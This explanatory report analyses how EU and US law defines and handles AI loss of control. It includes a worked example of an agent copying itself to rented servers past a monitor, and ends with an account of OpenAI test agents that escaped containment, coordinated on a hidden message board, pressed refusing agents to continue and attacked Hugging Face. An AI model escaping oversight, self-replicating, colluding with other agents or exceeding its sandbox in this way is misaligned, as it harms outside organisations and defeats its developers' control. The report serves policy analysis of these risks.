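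The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code's safety rules, opens with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under those rules. They warned that the Act's presumption could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

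Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Biological weapons and cyberattacks, the standard examples of misuse, appear in the same long sentence. The recital doesn't use the phrase "loss of control" or explain how an issue of control would become a disaster.

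### From six risks to four

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of them led the work on safety, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Yoshua Bengio helped draft Europe's rules on loss of control while chairing the main scientific review of the subject.

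The first draft, from November 2024, had six risks on its main list. Automated AI research was one of them, separate from loss of control, because it could speed up AI development so much that dangerous models would appear unpredictably. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had merged the two risks.

| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list |
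| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of control | A possible source of loss of control and other risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Further risks to consider | Further risks to consider |

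The merger makes sense if the worry is that a misaligned model will shape its successors, but less sense if the worry is speed. Suppose a perfectly obedient model made AI research ten times faster. People could still direct it, modify it and shut it down, but the company might have no time to test each new model properly, and could gain an enormous lead. The final text includes concentration of power among its further examples, so a company could consider these dangers separately, but it isn't required to.

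The European code treats loss of control as a risk category and automated research as one way it could happen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead given automated research its own threshold.

The final definition also leaves out the consequences of losing control. The third draft had defined loss of control as an inability to oversee and control autonomous models that might result in large-scale threats to safety or security, or in other systemic risks.

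### What the definition covers

Appendix 1.4 of the code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". It adds that such risks may emerge from any of these sources:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is in a test
- self-replication
- self-improvement
- deception
- resistance to goal modification
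- power-seeking behaviour
- autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems

This is a much lower bar than the one in the International AI Safety Report. Under the code, losing one of the three abilities is enough, even temporarily. An agent would qualify if its operators could switch it off at any moment but couldn't reliably direct it. Taken literally, "reliably" might cover every current model, since all of them sometimes ignore instructions, so the Act's definition of systemic risk has to exclude the trivial cases.

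The definition doesn't specify which humans must lose the ability. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut down other people's copies, but each of those people can still shut down their own. Whether that counts as loss of control probably depends on what the copies can do. The definition also doesn't require the model to resist. If a hospital depends on a model so heavily that switching it off would kill patients, it has arguably lost the ability to shut the model down, although every source in the appendix concerns the model's own traits or activities.

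The three other risks on the main list mostly concern people who use AI to do harm. For weapons and cyberattacks, the appendix refers to lowering the barriers for "malicious actors". Apart from weapons accidents, loss of control is the only listed risk that can happen without anyone intending harm. A company that complies with the code must apply the same procedure to loss of control as it does to terrorism.

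The code also lists what can give rise to any systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. The capabilities include evading human oversight, and the propensities include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. These lists correspond to the three conditions for loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out seven months later.

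### Taking one model through the code

Suppose a company is training a coding agent to sell in Europe. It must write a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It must complete this framework at least two weeks before release and, within five business days of completing it, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must include a forecast of when one of the company's models will exceed the highest level of risk its models have reached so far.

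The company then identifies the risks. It may conclude that many possible risks are not systemic for this agent, but it can't drop any of the four on the main list. It writes scenarios for each risk. In one scenario for loss of control, the agent copies itself to a rented server during a long task and keeps running after the customer cancels the job.

Next, the company analyses the scenario. It collects outside evidence such as records of past incidents, runs state-of-the-art tests, works out how the events could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. For example, it might tell the agent to copy itself to a realistically defended server and find that the agent succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6 per cent.

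The company compares this result with its own criteria. The code requires measurable risk tiers defined by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose the company's second tier begins at a 10 per cent success rate and its third at 50 per cent. The agent's 6 per cent is below both, but the company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Because the agent made only 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17 per cent. A careful company would therefore treat the agent as having reached the second tier.

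If the company decides the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards before proceeding, and hold back or restrict the release if necessary. For example, it might build a monitor that catches 95 per cent of successful copies. Even if the agent succeeds 17 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts would then succeed unnoticed. The company must repeat the identification, analysis and comparison with the monitor in place.

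The second result still depends on how often the agent will try. The chance of at least one unnoticed copy is under 1 per cent if the agent makes one attempt across all its customers, but about 57 per cent if it makes 100 independent attempts. The company therefore needs to know the agent's propensity as well as its capability. But the code requires it to define its tiers by capability and makes propensity optional.

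Finally, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office trusts it and it provides an interim report. In the Model Report, the company has to justify accepting the risk and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months while the agent remains one of its most capable products.

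The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the agent. It still chooses its own scenarios, tiers and margins, as it would under a purely voluntary framework, but a regulator receives its reasoning and can challenge it. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish summaries only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After release, the company has to monitor the agent, give independent evaluators free access to it, and report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

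| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must therefore report escaped weights sooner than a death, probably because copies can spread while officials wait for the report. Loss of control has no deadline of its own. If the agent resisted a shutdown command for an hour and harmed nobody, the company would have to consider this a near miss in its own assessments, but none of the four deadlines would apply.

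### Who follows the code

The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, Samwald and colleagues note that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

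The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models. These companies have the same legal duties as the signatories if their models pose systemic risk and are on the EU market, but they can propose their own way of meeting those duties. The safety chapter has no practical effect on most of the smaller signatories because their models are not advanced enough.

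The code is also provisional. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a tool for complying with the Act while outside bodies develop technical standards. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere. It has already influenced OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control in almost the same words.

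### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

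The Commission can also demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to the findings before it is fined. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

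It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández, of the news service Agence Europe, reported before August that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone, and wanted the EU to recruit as the UK AI Security Institute does, with much higher pay than is usual in government. They also warned that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

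The office has since begun to do some of this. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The office is still monitoring automated research, though it may have been dropped from the main list.

### The first inquiries

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run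 in environments they can't break out of. In Dublin five days later, she said the other subjects were outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

The European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The AI Office asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent scientists appointed in June, contributed some of the questions.

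The Commission called the summer's events loss of control, although they fell short of the International AI Safety Report's definition. That usage fits the code's lower threshold, so the Commission can question a company about loss of control without claiming that anything irreversible has happened or nearly happened.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

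In May, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit the incident report required by the AI Act. This possible breach is simpler to establish than the others because the Commission doesn't have to decide how dangerous the models were or whether the company's safeguards were good enough. It does have to show that the Act applied to the test.

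### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before its developer places it on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the inquiries raise the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers think the pre-market exemption means the Act does not cover the summer's incidents.

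The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The agents reached real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their tests contained, so the tests may not meet this definition and may still be exempt. The wording allows this reading, although it would be odd for a company that planned a test on real systems to have more duties than one whose model reached them by accident.

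The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. The people who spoke to Bloomberg added that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code supports this view, since signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the law it helps companies follow, so it doesn't settle the legal question.

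Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation. Its main concepts concern putting things on the market, and it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that nobody can buy yet. Restricting or recalling such a model would achieve little. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that never leaves the laboratory. It is stronger if the developer later releases the model, because what happened in testing is then evidence of whether the company properly assessed a product it put on the market.

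The code has a similar gap. A company must run lighter tests throughout development, but the full assessment is due only "before placing the model on the market" and when something important changes afterwards. This timing suits misuse better than loss of control, which can happen while only the company's own staff use the model.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the legal powers but told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that, in practice, a company can respond to an incident by saying that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one.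 Pandit wants regulators to clarify which precautions they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

That last idea would probably do more than a fine to prevent a repeat of the summer's incidents. But it would restrict how a company conducts its research, the activity the exemption protects. If the Commission opens proceedings, it may have to defend its reading of the exemption before the EU's courts.

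### Where humanity's survival fits

The code's commitments and list of risks do not mention human extinction or the survival of humanity. The closest language is "risks to society as a whole", which comes from the Act, and a note that some systemic risks are permanently irreversible. Recital 110 of the Act explicitly describes the largest scale of harm, a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

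The law does not exclude extinction either. The death of everyone in Europe would have a significant impact on the EU market, so that risk could meet the Act's definition. A company could therefore write an extinction scenario, estimate its probability and explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable. The code requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, and its recitals invoke the precautionary principle where scientific evidence is incomplete. An official could argue that a company should not ignore an outcome that the International AI Safety Report discusses.

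But a company could probably also complete every step without considering extinction. Suppose its worst scenario for loss of control is an agent that deletes customers' data and disrupts hospitals for a week. The company tests for this, adds safeguards, and reports the risk on a scale measured in euros, which is one of the formats the code suggests. If the top band is "more than €1 billion", a blackout that costs €2 billion and human extinction fall into the same band. The company would need the same safeguards for both, and would have no reason to work out which its model could cause.

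## American laws and bills that name loss of control

Two American states have written into law a category of AI harm that covers both a costly blackout and human extinction, whereas in Europe a company can choose whether to use a scale with such a category. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, treats an AI risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York has since adopted the same definition. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, two US senators introduced a bill that defines loss of control much more broadly and sets no minimum harm, but Congress has not passed it.

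### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material". The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

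- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause describes misuse, and the last clause describes loss of control without using the phrase. The statute doesn't define "evading". On a literal reading, a model that refused to help a user poison someone would be evading that user's control. The minimum harm excludes such cases, because the refusal wouldn't seriously injure 50 people.

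The phrase "loss of control" itself appears twice. One of the legislature's findings lists it with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as a danger from "malicious uses and malfunctions", which are also two of the International AI Safety Report's three groups of risks. It appears again in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
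2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

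Under California's SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, although the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* includes "major property damage" in the loss-of-control clause, but the enacted clause covers only death and bodily injury. Property damage alone has to exceed $1 billion and fall under the separate clause on catastrophic risk.

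These rules could miss a serious escape. Suppose an agent copies its weights to a thousand rented servers and nobody gets hurt. The clauses on weights and loss of control both require an injury, and the damage would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had used deception to get past its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. If there were no controls to get past, the developer might not have to report it. Under the European code, a company would have five days to report a serious breach of this kind.

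SB 53 has stronger rules for models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. By default, they must also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. These duties have become more important because many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

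The public will learn little from these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The criticism is fair because SB 53 sets up no government testing programme that could check a company's account.

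The computing threshold may be a bigger gap. If Jared Kaplan's figures for Anthropic count operations as the statute does, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it and are not frontier models under California law. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition.

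### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set the minimum harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it on 19 December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's law was in force.

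The amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and the two states require identical frameworks. The extract in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* also contains California's clause on loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". However, when Hochul signed the act, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, about a fifth of the time California allows.

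New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to run the scheme. The office can write rules, so it could specify what counts as loss of control, but it could not remove the injury requirement because that is in the statute.

Federal policy may limit both laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York's new office can approve federal rules as another way to meet the duty to report incidents, and that California's Office of Emergency Services can do the same if those rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

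### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill counts any of seven kinds of AI behaviour as a "loss-of-control scenario". The mildest are acting contrary to instructions and departing from operators' rules. Others include changing safety constraints without authorisation, pursuing unintended goals, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The last covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

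Only that last part requires harm, and it doesn't specify how much. "Harmful to humanity" could mean a threat to the species or just something bad for people. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a file would meet the definition, and so would a system that nobody could switch off.

The bill would have the Department of Energy test models and collect data on how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss-of-control scenarios. This definition is so wide that the department would nearly always find an incident very likely. For example, a model that disobeys once in every 1,000 tasks has a better than 99 per cent chance of disobeying at least once in 5,000 tests. To learn anything useful, the department would have to record the type and severity of each incident.

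Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. They could not release a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require models to pass the programme's tests, so a developer that complied could release a model that had subverted every shutdown mechanism in them, unless Congress then passed another law.

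Unlike SB 53, the bill addresses humanity's survival directly, in the provisions that create duties. The programme must help Congress determine whether AI systems could escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". It must also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. In securitization theory, this is a securitizing move with an exceptional measure, which the 2023 extinction statement lacked. The senators' colleagues have so far not accepted this move.

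The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In a September 2026 letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent attacks by rogue agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before its pre-election recess. By December there had been no vote. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

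### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines parts of both approaches. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but its list of critical safety incidents drops the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

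This change would cover the agent on a thousand servers, but it would leave "loss of control" without a definition or a minimum level of harm, so officials would have to decide whether the deleted file counts. The bill also allows the Commerce Department to raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not to lower it, even if better algorithms let developers build more dangerous models with less computing power.

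| Law or bill | When loss of control counts | Time to report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | It causes death or bodily injury | 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | It causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any one of seven kinds of behaviour, most of them harmless in mild cases | None, because the government does the testing | Not passed |
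| FRONTIER Act | Always, but the bill does not define it | 72 hours | Not passed |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to committees on 23 July.

### What a numerical floor does

A numerical floor, such as California's 50 people or $1 billion, gives a court or agency a question it can decide. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a company had briefly "lost control" of an agent. Under a numerical floor, they could still dispute which injuries were serious and whether two accidents were a single incident, but courts routinely settle such questions.

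A minimum harm threshold also keeps minor mishaps out of the category. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that without a workable definition, people may raise false alarms about events that fall short of loss of control, and the public may then dismiss the idea as speculative. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition seems especially vulnerable to this problem. A threshold is also politically useful, because a legislator who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can still vote to prevent an accident that injures 51 people.

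It might even protect against extinction. Extinction would exceed the floor of 50 deaths, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophic incident. If a developer actually reduces the chance of any catastrophic incident to 1 in 10,000, the chance that its model causes extinction is no higher than that.

California's law puts an accident that injures 60 people in the same category as one that kills eight billion. Although a 1 in 10,000 chance may be acceptable for the smaller accident and terrible for the larger one, the law does not require stronger precautions against the larger one.

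This could distort a company's priorities. Suppose it can afford only one of two safeguards. One cuts the chance of an accident that injures 60 people from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, which prevents three injuries on average. The other cuts the chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which prevents 400,000 deaths on average. A company that only wants fewer catastrophic incidents will buy the first. It might also decide that a 1 in 10,000 risk is not "material" and leave it out of its assessment, because the statute doesn't specify how likely a material risk must be.

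A defender of the floor could reply that the extinction figures are guesses, while engineers may have real data on accidents. It would be hard to fine a company for neglecting a probability nobody can measure. This is a good reason not to base penalties on such estimates, but a weaker reason to treat the two outcomes alike, since the law could require a separate plan for irreversible harm without requiring anyone to calculate its probability.

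SB 53 lets developers define several tiers of risk but doesn't require them to, and one of the legislature's findings mentions care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" falls below an economic threshold that federal agencies use to identify national-level events, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. They describe the boundaries as inexact. Still, a law with a second, higher threshold would at least distinguish recoverable disasters from permanent ones.

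The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to have outside verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and magnitude. If a verifier values a life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people has an expected cost of about $510, compared with $80 billion for the same chance of killing everyone. The number of deaths therefore matters even above the floor, but the result depends on the verifier's guess at the chance of extinction.

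Floors also handle small events poorly, because they measure damage and loss of control can be serious before it does any. If engineers recover an escaped agent an hour before it would have shut down a power grid, it does no damage, but regulators would learn more from that event than from many accidents. California's single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as a hundred separate failures that each injure ten people. A floor therefore seems reasonable for deciding which dangers a company must plan for, but poor for deciding which incidents it must report.

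### Washington in late 2026

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products posed existential risks. Solender reports that their warnings revived several bills in Congress, including one from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that people can use. Senate negotiators also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

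In a post on 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and "destroying Humanity" a hoax. Two weeks later, the Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hawley then held a hearing on rogue agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he used it to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for their agents' attacks, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

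The administration chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly, as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. None of these terms mentions loss of control, though an auditor could examine whether a company can shut down its own agents.

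Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

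The accord's title uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the administration's term covers even simple systems such as spam filters (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the word more narrowly, for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control.

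Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. The reported test for blocking a model does not name loss of control. If "catastrophic risk" means what it does in California law, a judge could stop a model that was evading its developer only if it risked causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

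Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for further measures on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen list them as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Their summary does not mention loss of control, but the pause addresses it most directly, since it would give people time to find a model's faults before the model could pass them on to its successor. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

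David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies support because they keep competitors out. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, and 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million.

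Sacks's objection is about cost and competition, and does not address whether people could lose control of AI. It is also weaker against laws that exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's main duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Exempting those models would avoid the costs that Sacks describes, but it would leave out the kind of model that has already copied itself from one country to another in tests.

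## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the United Nations panel's reading

The best documented of the rogue-agent attacks that alarmed Congress in September 2026 began that July, during a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Without being told to, agents that should have worked alone in closed test environments got onto the internet, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In September, a United Nations scientific panel devoted its first brief to the attack and treated it as evidence about the risk of losing human control.

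### From a missing file to an attack

The agents had started communicating two months earlier, during training. A technical report OpenAI published on 26 August describes an agent that needed a file it could not reach. On 12 May, the agent left a note on an internal service that supplies agents with software. In the note, it asked any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes there and left their own, using the service as a message board.

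| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Swapped notes and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the software service | Staff traced a security alert to the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the service through heavy use | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service (which wiped the board) and restarted the tests |
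| 8–10 July | Set up a new board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 13–19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research network | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later examined the agents' messages and transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

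OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. They divided up the work: one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and "recruiters" persuaded agents that were running out of time to try experiments likely to ruin their own tasks.

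A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another wrote that it should not harm outside systems without authorisation and paused, but it carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The damage was small. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to cybersecurity tests. It also reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

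### What the agents were after

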